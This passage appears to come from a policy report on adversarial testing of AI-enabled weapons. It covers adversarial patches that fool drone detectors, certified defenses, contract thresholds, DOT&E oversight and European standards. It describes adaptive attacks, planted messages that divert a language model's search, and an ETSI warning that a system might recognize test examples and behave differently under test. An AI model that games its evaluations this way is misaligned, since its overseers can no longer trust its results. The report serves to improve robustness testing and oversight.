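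Certified defenses, such as randomized smoothing, come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, which gives a *lower* bound on robustness. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard was the first defense to provide such a proof against patches that hide objects, and it reduced performance on ordinary images by less than 1%. The small reduction is encouraging, but the proof covers only the objects that the method can certify.

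Zheng and colleagues compared two certified defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, with nine uncertified ones. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed people and false detections. The scores below are for one type of patch against YOLOv3, a widely used detector.

| Defense | One patch in the scene | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
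| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5 | 68.3 | No result |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2 | 68.9 | No result |
| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 |

These figures show performance against one attack, so the level that the certified defenses can guarantee may be even lower. ObjectSeeker also needs a limit on the number and size of patches, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number. An enemy who can paint more or larger patches has no reason to stay within that limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that defeats some certified defenses by making changes larger than their proofs cover, so the image is mislabeled even though the proofs are correct.

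Officials could nevertheless use the two kinds of evidence together. Suppose a proof guarantees that a detector will find at least 30% of patched tanks in a test set, and the best attack leaves it finding 41%. Its worst-case score on those images, for patches within the stated limits, must lie between 30% and 41%. The detector would therefore fail a requirement of 80% and meet one of 25%. To judge it against a requirement of 35%, officials would need a better attack or a stronger proof.

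### How one requirement can produce opposite verdicts

The figures in this example are invented. A contract requires a drone's detector to find at least 80% of tanks that carry an adversarial patch covering up to 5% of the visible surface. Without a patch, the detector finds 285 tanks in 300 images, or 95%.

Testers first use a stock attack, a published patch designed for a different detector. The drone's detector finds 246 of the 300 tanks, or 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 86%. A red team then studies a copy of the detector and its protective filter and designs an adaptive patch of the same size. The detector now finds 123 tanks, or 41%, with an interval of about 36% to 47%.

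The contract doesn't specify which attack to use, so the contractor can claim a pass and the red team can report a failure. Other gaps in the wording can also change the verdict.

| What the contract leaves open | Lenient choice | Strict choice |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Stock patch: 82%, pass | Adaptive patch: 41%, fail |
| Allowance for chance, with the stock patch | The measured share must reach 80%: pass | The bottom of the interval must reach 80%: it is 77%, fail |
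| Several patches | Average of 39 patches at 82% and one at 41%: 81%, pass | Worst patch: 41%, fail |
| Size of the stock patch | 5% of the surface: 82%, pass | 10% of the surface: 210 of 300 found, or 70%, fail |

More trials would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. To raise the lower end of the interval above 80%, the detector would have to find 254 of the 300 tanks, or 82% over about 1,540 trials. Even if it did so with the stock patch, it would still miss more than half the tanks that carried the adaptive one. The interval around 41% has the same limitation, since it applies only to this adaptive patch, not to one a better team might design.

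If the red team tried hundreds of patches on the same 300 images and reported the most damaging one, that patch would look somewhat stronger than it is because of luck. The contractor could fairly ask for a final test of the patch on new images.

Averages hide weaknesses in real tests as well. Zheng and colleagues found almost the same average precision for PAD (76.1) and NutNet (76.5) across 11 detectors and a range of patches, but PAD's worst score was 41.0, compared with 55.8 for NutNet. If the threshold were 50, both would pass on the average, but only NutNet would pass on the worst case. The worst case is the better measure for a weapon because an enemy would use the patch that works best.

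### From digital images to printed patches

Digital scores also do not reliably predict results in physical scenes. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and took 540 pictures with a phone, varying the light, the angle and the distance up to 9 meters. As distance increased, the patches became less effective and average precision rose from about 60 to 85. Defenses scored 30% to 50% lower when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on than at other angles. A tester could therefore raise a weapon's score considerably by taking most of the pictures from the side.

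Printing the patches also changed which defenses did best. PAD had been among the leaders in the digital tests, but many others did better than it against printed patches because it tended to mistake people for patches. Most defenses that did well digitally also did well in print, so the digital results were still of some use. The experiment involved pedestrians a few meters from a phone, so it can't show how a drone would perform against a tank a kilometer away.

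This is a good argument against a purely digital threshold. A program can still set a threshold for a field trial if it fixes the distances, angles and lighting and reports each condition separately. Such a trial costs more than a software test, but weapons programs already pay for field trials of other countermeasures.

### Patches that appear after the test

An enemy can respond to a fielded weapon with patterns that the weapon's developers have never seen. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, SAC, a patch-finding defense, achieved an average precision of only 4.2 against a type of patch called AdvCloak. After they retrained it on a large collection that did not include AdvCloak, it scored 71.3. The same approach helped Adyolo, another patch-finding defense, less, raising its score from 8.2 to 37.5 against a pattern designed for T-shirts. Training on more kinds of patch can improve a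 defense against new ones, but not reliably.

*Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a review by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues from the Dutch research organization TNO, says that developers of machine learning systems can't know every adversarial example a model will face. It recommends periodically repeating adversarial training with previously unknown examples.

Testers can also apply a threshold repeatedly. The drone might have to reach 80% again every year and whenever troops encounter a new kind of patch. The fact that enemies adapt is therefore a stronger objection to a permanent certificate than to a numerical threshold. Testers would also have to change the patches each time. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from the European standards body ETSI, warns that a system might recognize the test examples and pass by behaving differently than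 it normally does.

Contractors could fairly object that they can't set a fixed price for withstanding attacks nobody has invented. The contract could specify the attacker's resources, such as 30 days and a copy of the model, and the government could pay for improvements when an attack outside those terms appears. The government could also set a maximum delay for updates, which Directive 3000.09 lacks, since developers can control that delay more easily than the enemy's next attack.

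### Secrecy and the program's discretion

A published threshold could help an enemy, but the test conditions would probably help more than the required score. An enemy would learn little about how to defeat a detector from knowing that it had to find 80% of patched tanks, but would try larger patches after learning that testers had used only patches covering up to 5% of a tank's surface. A public rule can require a minimum score and a range of patch sizes to test without giving the figures for either.

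Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues could correct 13 inflated claims because the team behind each defense had released its code or supplied it on request. All but one team, which didn't reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked. Outsiders can't check a classified weapon this way, so a second team with security clearance would have to do it. Brink and colleagues add that some research on attacks may remain unpublished because it is confidential. The published attacks may therefore understate what a well-funded enemy can do.

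The right threshold also depends on the weapon, so a single department-wide figure would be too strict for some programs and far too lenient for others. Missing one in five tanks carrying adversarial patches may be tolerable for a cheap drone that flies in large numbers, but mistaking one ambulance in five for a tank would be unacceptable for any weapon.

That argument explains why the Pentagon has no universal threshold, but not why it doesn't require each program to set its own. Directive 3000.09 only makes minimum thresholds a research priority. A binding manual could order each program to choose a threshold, justify it and get an outside office's approval. Without outside approval, a program manager could wait for the test results and then set the threshold just below them.

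Numerical thresholds also suit some components better than others. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define and measure than attacks on classifiers, because a "harmful" answer has no formal definition, the attacker can write almost anything, and people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers in earlier work used adaptive attacks to break more than 50 published defenses. It predicts fewer such checks on language models because running the attacks costs so much.

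A weapons program can narrow the problem by measuring a specific event. For a language model that suggests where a drone should search, testers could count how many of 300 planted messages diverted the search from its proper area. The result would be weak evidence of the model's general safety, but officials could compare it with a threshold.

### Alternatives to a single pass mark

The most direct alternative is a threshold with a complete threat model. The contract in the example could give an independent team a copy of the detector and 30 days to design the worst patch it can, covering up to 5% of the surface, and require 80% detection against that patch. Passing against the stock patch would no longer be enough, and the drone would fail with 41% detection. The result would still depend on the team's skill, so the government would need to choose the team carefully and not just accept the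 lowest bid.

A requirement could instead set a minimum for the attacker's effort, such as 20 days of work by a capable team to find a patch that brings detection below 80%. This would be useful against an enemy with little time or expertise. It's less convincing against an army, because one laboratory can find the pattern once and send it to every tank crew. A long search may also mean that the team took the wrong approach. Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the defenses' original evaluations.

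A required margin limits how far a detector's score may fall under attack. If the limit is 15 percentage points, the detector, which ordinarily scores 95%, passes with the stock patch, which lowers its score by 13 points, and fails with the adaptive one, which lowers it by 54. The same margin could apply to programs with different targets and sensors. But on its own it would favor poor detectors. One that found 60% of ordinary tanks and 50% of patched ones would pass, so a program would also need a minimum score.

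Mandatory disclosure requires no pass mark. Testers would have to tell the official who decides whether to field the weapon what access, time and tools the red team had, and how the detector scored against the worst patch at several sizes. The official could still field a drone that finds only 41% of patched tanks, perhaps because troops urgently need it and the enemy has few patches. But the official would do so knowingly, and an auditor could later ask for the reasons. Disclosure also remains useful as attacks improve, since the rule doesn't depend on any particular attack. The weakness of disclosure is that nothing happens if the official ignores the report.

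### European measures without required values

European documents on testing AI list several measures of robustness. The European Defence Agency published a white paper in May 2025 that drew on specialists from defense ministries, companies and universities. It describes its approach as "food for thought" and is addressed mainly to EU defense ministries, which don't have to follow its recommendations.

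In an annex, the European Defence Agency group defines robustness as the ability to maintain the intended performance "under any circumstances". The corresponding metric is to measure delays, errors and deviations, introduce errors and "simulate attacks", but the group doesn't specify which attacks or what score would be acceptable. It also lists robustness to adversarially altered inputs as one of five things to evaluate under reliability, again without giving a value. For "AI self-protection", which includes preventing reverse engineering, the entry under metrics is "None".

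The annex does contain a formula for availability, the share of time that a system works. It divides the average time to failure by the sum of that time and the average time to recovery. If new patches defeated a drone for 15 days in every 60, its availability would be 75%, but the group doesn't say whether that would be good enough.

ETSI's report gives testers much more technical detail. It compares 20 ways to generate adversarial examples and rates them from low to very high on features such as computing efficiency and the quality of the examples. It also describes criteria for when to stop testing, including one based on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. A test case passes if it doesn't reveal a vulnerability. The report covers only machine-learning components, not their integration into a larger system such as a drone.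 Any numerical value in it would be a recommendation, because its list of defined verbs includes "should" and "may" but not "shall", the word ETSI uses for requirements.

European lawmakers left the same gap in civilian rules. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure, and mentions adversarial examples and poisoning, but doesn't specify how to evaluate them. This is probably because researchers still disagree about how to measure robustness. *Auto-ART* identifies five incompatible approaches in current use, and lawmakers would have to justify choosing one before they could justify a numerical threshold. Military secrecy can't be the reason for the omission, because the Act excludes AI used solely for military purposes.

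## What is known of adversarial testing in practice

The Pentagon's rules require live-fire testers to include evasion attacks, and DOT&E can refuse a weak test plan. Programs' test reports would provide direct evidence of what they do, but the detailed results for AI-enabled weapons are mostly secret. Public audits and DOT&E's annual reports show how often DOT&E rejects plans, what its testers lack and how many people remain to check the testers' work.

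### The baseline in 2023

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, found that existing research considered attackers with unimpeded access to the model. The committee thought such attacks unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. It also found that researchers measured robustness on benchmark datasets that could not simulate attacks in combat, and that defenses built for known attacks failed against new ones. The effects of attacks on people working with AI, such as an operator who approves targets that a classifier proposes, were also poorly understood.

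The finding on access applies better to an aircraft that returns to base than to a munition that may land unexploded in enemy territory. The committee qualified the finding, noting that an attack developed on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one.

The committee's main remedy was "zero trust", a security approach in which every user, device and data source has to keep proving its identity. The Pentagon was then applying it only to its enterprise systems, and the committee wanted the Air Force to extend it to all AI-enabled systems. The committee thought zero trust could cover much, if not all, of the ways to attack AI. That seems too optimistic about evasion, because a drone's computer can confirm that an image came from its own camera and still be fooled by what the enemy painted on the tank.

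The committee also recommended research on how much ordinary performance a model loses when developers make it more resistant to attack. It suggested that red teams study two kinds of enemy, one who relies on camouflage and concealment without breaking into any network, and one who breaks in and then attacks the model.

Test ranges were another weakness. *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems* (DiNardo, 2024) describes a Pentagon report released in August 2023 alongside an AI workshop led by DOT&E. According to that report, no range was ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, so the testing office turned to portable kits.

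The rules have changed a great deal since then, especially with the manuals DOT&E issued in December 2024. Testers' resources show less sign of change. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that DOT&E believed testers still lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and several other technologies. DOT&E expected the manuals to help but also wanted more resources.

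### What DOT&E reported for fiscal 2025

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year that ended on 30 September 2025. Its summary counts the weapons and other systems that performed well enough in the evaluations published that year.

| DOT&E's judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable, which includes reliability, safety and training | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
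| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

These counts cover all types of equipment and do not list AI-enabled systems separately. The better survivability figure may be due to chance. If the underlying rate had stayed at 30%, DOT&E would find six or more survivable systems out of 12 about one time in eight.

The six systems that fell short on survivability did so mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. DOT&E also reported that testers used cyber threats more often than electromagnetic threats or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Adversarial patches, such as a pattern painted on a tank, do not belong to any of these groups, so even an excellent test of them would not appear in this comparison.

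In fiscal 2025 DOT&E, which has the power to refuse test plans, approved 87 individual test plans and 28 broader test strategies or master plans, and rejected one of each. It rejected both because the programs lacked the resources to validate their simulations, not because of weak adversarial testing.

Two rejections out of 117 do not prove that DOT&E accepted weak attacks in the other plans, because programs may improve a draft before they submit it and DOT&E often attaches conditions to its approval. A common reason for a condition was an incomplete plan for testing survivability across the whole system and the full range of non-kinetic threats. A reviewer could use such a condition to demand a harder evasion test, but the summary does not show whether any reviewer did.

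DOT&E judged the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, much as in earlier years. Two of the problems it listed are especially relevant to learned models. Some programs tested a system that did not represent the one they fielded, which could easily happen if developers retrained a classifier after the test. Others put networks or subsystems off limits to cyber testers. If the hypothetical drone program put its store of training images off limits, the cyber team could not find out whether an intruder could poison them.

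The Senate Armed Services Committee asked DOT&E for a report called "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability", which DOT&E lists as complete in a table of work for Congress. This entry is the closest match to the subject. It gives only the report's title and status, but DOT&E has evidently had to address the question.

In a broader audit of weapon test policy in December 2025, GAO, which audits for Congress, made 13 recommendations, including that testers should help shape a program's acquisition strategy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Involving testers earlier would help with adversarial testing, because they could ask for access to the model before anyone signs the contract. In a separate audit of Navy testing, GAO recommended a coherent plan for investing in digital test facilities, and the Navy accepted the recommendation. These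 recommendations could make adversarial tests easier to run, but they are not evidence that a program has run one.

### Staff, red teams and ranges

The May 2025 order to cut DOT&E's staff left far fewer civilians to oversee each program. Before the cut, DOT&E had about two programs on its oversight list for each authorized civilian post. Afterward it had almost six, even though the list was shorter. By September 2025, staffing had partly recovered and the ratio had fallen to about four. These ratios exclude military staff and contractors.

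The Office of Senator Warren (2026) links the shorter list to the reorganization, but the reorganization is only part of the explanation. According to DOT&E, its staff reviewed the list against criteria such as cost, military importance and congressional interest. They merged some entries, and ended operational oversight of others but kept them under live-fire oversight. So the drop of 92 entries does not mean that 92 weapons lost all outside scrutiny.

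The effects on the remaining staff are more worrying. GAO (2026) found that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. A halt to work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. DOT&E also lost some secure workspace, making it harder for action officers, who follow individual programs, to oversee classified work. Some officers now cover more programs, or areas of warfare in which they have no expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). An officer without a background in machine learning may not recognize that a test plan relies on an outdated patch.

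The cuts also removed senior civilians who, in GAO's words, had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. That standing could matter as much as technical skill, because someone has to tell a general that a painted pattern defeats a weapon he wants to field, and insist on the point when he disagrees.

DOT&E says it has kept its objectivity and independence. Its judgments of test adequacy for fiscal 2025 were in line with earlier years, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the cuts because the fiscal year ended only four months after the order. The Defense Department as a whole shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, and GAO found that it did not consistently analyze the effects, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026). By June 2026, after an inquiry from Congress, DOT&E was analyzing its own workforce and workload.

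Military Times reported that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more middle-tier programs, but by February 2026 its oversight list still covered only a small share of them.

*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's latest annual report, calls for more trained cyber red teams and for staff who can collect and analyze enough data to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems. It also calls for cyber teams to understand how attackers and defenders use AI in cyberspace. That knowledge would help a team break into a contractor's network, but designing a pattern that fools a camera's classifier takes different skills.

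The same chapter asks for equipment well suited to such a trial. DOT&E wants movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys, to imitate enemy air defenses. A red team could put its own patterns on these replicas and fly the drone over them. DOT&E also calls for better ranges for unmanned systems and for a simulated range where developers can test the hardware and software of autonomous weapons. The requests show that DOT&E considered these needs unmet in March 2026, though they do not establish that every range is still as unready as in 2023.

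### Pressure to field weapons faster

On 28 September 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. Some of these use machine learning to distinguish a drone from a bird or a friendly aircraft, though the memo applies whether or not they do. As ExecutiveGov describes it, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Several of its terms affect testing:

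- Officials must use another service's or agency's existing test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while staff complete the longer-term documentation.
- An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the group that coordinates counter-drone work.

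Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on a new version of the guidance dated 5 November. The new version directs officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections concerned lawyers and reporting lines, not testing.

There is a case for treating delay as a risk, because drones have been flying over American bases and an undefended base cannot stop them. Suppose a counter-drone gun stops 70% of ordinary drones but only 20% of those with an adversarial pattern. Fielding it before the red team has finished still protects the base better than fielding nothing, as long as commanders know about the weakness. The argument is much weaker if a pattern or false signal can make the gun fire at a friendly helicopter, because the base might then be safer without the gun until testers have measured that risk.

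Reusing test results could help or harm. If one service runs a demanding adversarial test, the others can use the results without paying for their own test. But they can also reuse results from a test with an old patch. A careful official could cite the phrase "same threat" to object that an enemy with a new pattern is a different threat. A new pattern less clearly counts as a "material change" that allows another safety review, because the system itself has not changed.

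Officials must explain a refusal, but ExecutiveGov does not mention a similar requirement for approving a system after a weak test. An official who doubts the evidence therefore faces more paperwork than one who accepts it, which creates an incentive to approve.

Meanwhile, the department is building new organizations for autonomous weapons. In the summer of 2026, Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). According to the National Law Review, this office will probably handle developmental testing, and the Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare will probably handle operational testing, training and deployment. Testers would then belong to the organization that fields the weapons, as they would under the command proposed in the Senate bill, though DOT&E could still check the programs it oversees.

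Project Agincourt, the effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, has until 1 October 2027 to give the command its initial capability. A 30 November memo from the project's leaders set earlier deadlines for guidance to the forces, career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The drone exercise in DARPA's SABER program would probably still be under way then, so some autonomous systems could reach troops before testers can learn from the exercise.

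### Field use as a test

According to its annual report, DOT&E now plans to combine data from contractors' trials, developmental testing and the use of early versions in the field, as well as formal operational tests. It aims to support faster fielding and find faults while they are cheaper to fix.

Developers can learn things from real use that they cannot learn on a test range. Enemy troops may combine netting, smoke and paint in a way that no red team has considered. A program that collects images of these attempts, retrains the model quickly and tests the update could end up with a model that is harder to fool than if it had waited two years for a perfect test.

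Learning about attacks from failures in the field wastes weapons. If a unit launches 20 drones a day, the enemy introduces a pattern that makes 60% of them fail, and developers need 15 days to respond, the unit wastes 180 of its 300 drones. A red team might have found the same pattern beforehand with a few printed sheets and a borrowed vehicle. Failures in the field are also harder to interpret, since a drone that finds no target may have been fooled by an adversarial patch or may have flown over an area with no targets.

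An enemy can also choose when to first use an adversarial pattern. An army with a highly effective one has reason to save it for a major offensive, so troops could complete months of successful missions beforehand without learning of it. This is the main difference from a mechanical fault, which appears sooner or later as troops use the equipment.

DOT&E's findings support some of these doubts. The first reason it lists for inadequate or only partly adequate testing in fiscal 2025 is a lack of operational testing before early fielding. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, it could not fully judge performance because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data. Field data is therefore most useful after a serious adversarial test, when developers know which weaknesses to watch for.

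### What secrecy hides

A weapons program has good reason to hide both successes and failures in adversarial testing. If a red team defeated a drone's classifier and developers fixed it, announcing the fix would tell the enemy that older drones might still have the weakness. A delay or redesign could be the best evidence that adversarial testing works, but the program would probably attribute it to a general technical problem or give no reason. The minimum thresholds that Directive 3000.09 makes a research priority could also exist without outsiders knowing.

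Even unclassified documents may not be public. The Pentagon did not announce the new doctrine on choosing targets that it approved in April 2026. In June, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV revealed that the doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The doctrine is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018 and lacks this important change in how the military expects to use AI.

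A lack of reported adversarial tests is stronger evidence that none took place when such tests would be more likely to be reported. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that weapons programs run demanding adversarial tests and, if they do, a 20% chance that DOT&E's public summary would mention one. Finding no mention should lower the observer's estimate only to about 44%. But if auditors with security clearance had searched the programs' files, and would have reported such tests 90% of the time, their silence should lower the estimate from 50% to about 9%.

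DOT&E's public summary resembles the 20% case. It counts systems of every kind and leaves most technical detail to other reports, so it doesn't show whether programs neglect adversarial attack or test for it well. The completed report for the Senate Armed Services Committee is a more promising source, because the committee asked specifically about testing the survivability of AI.
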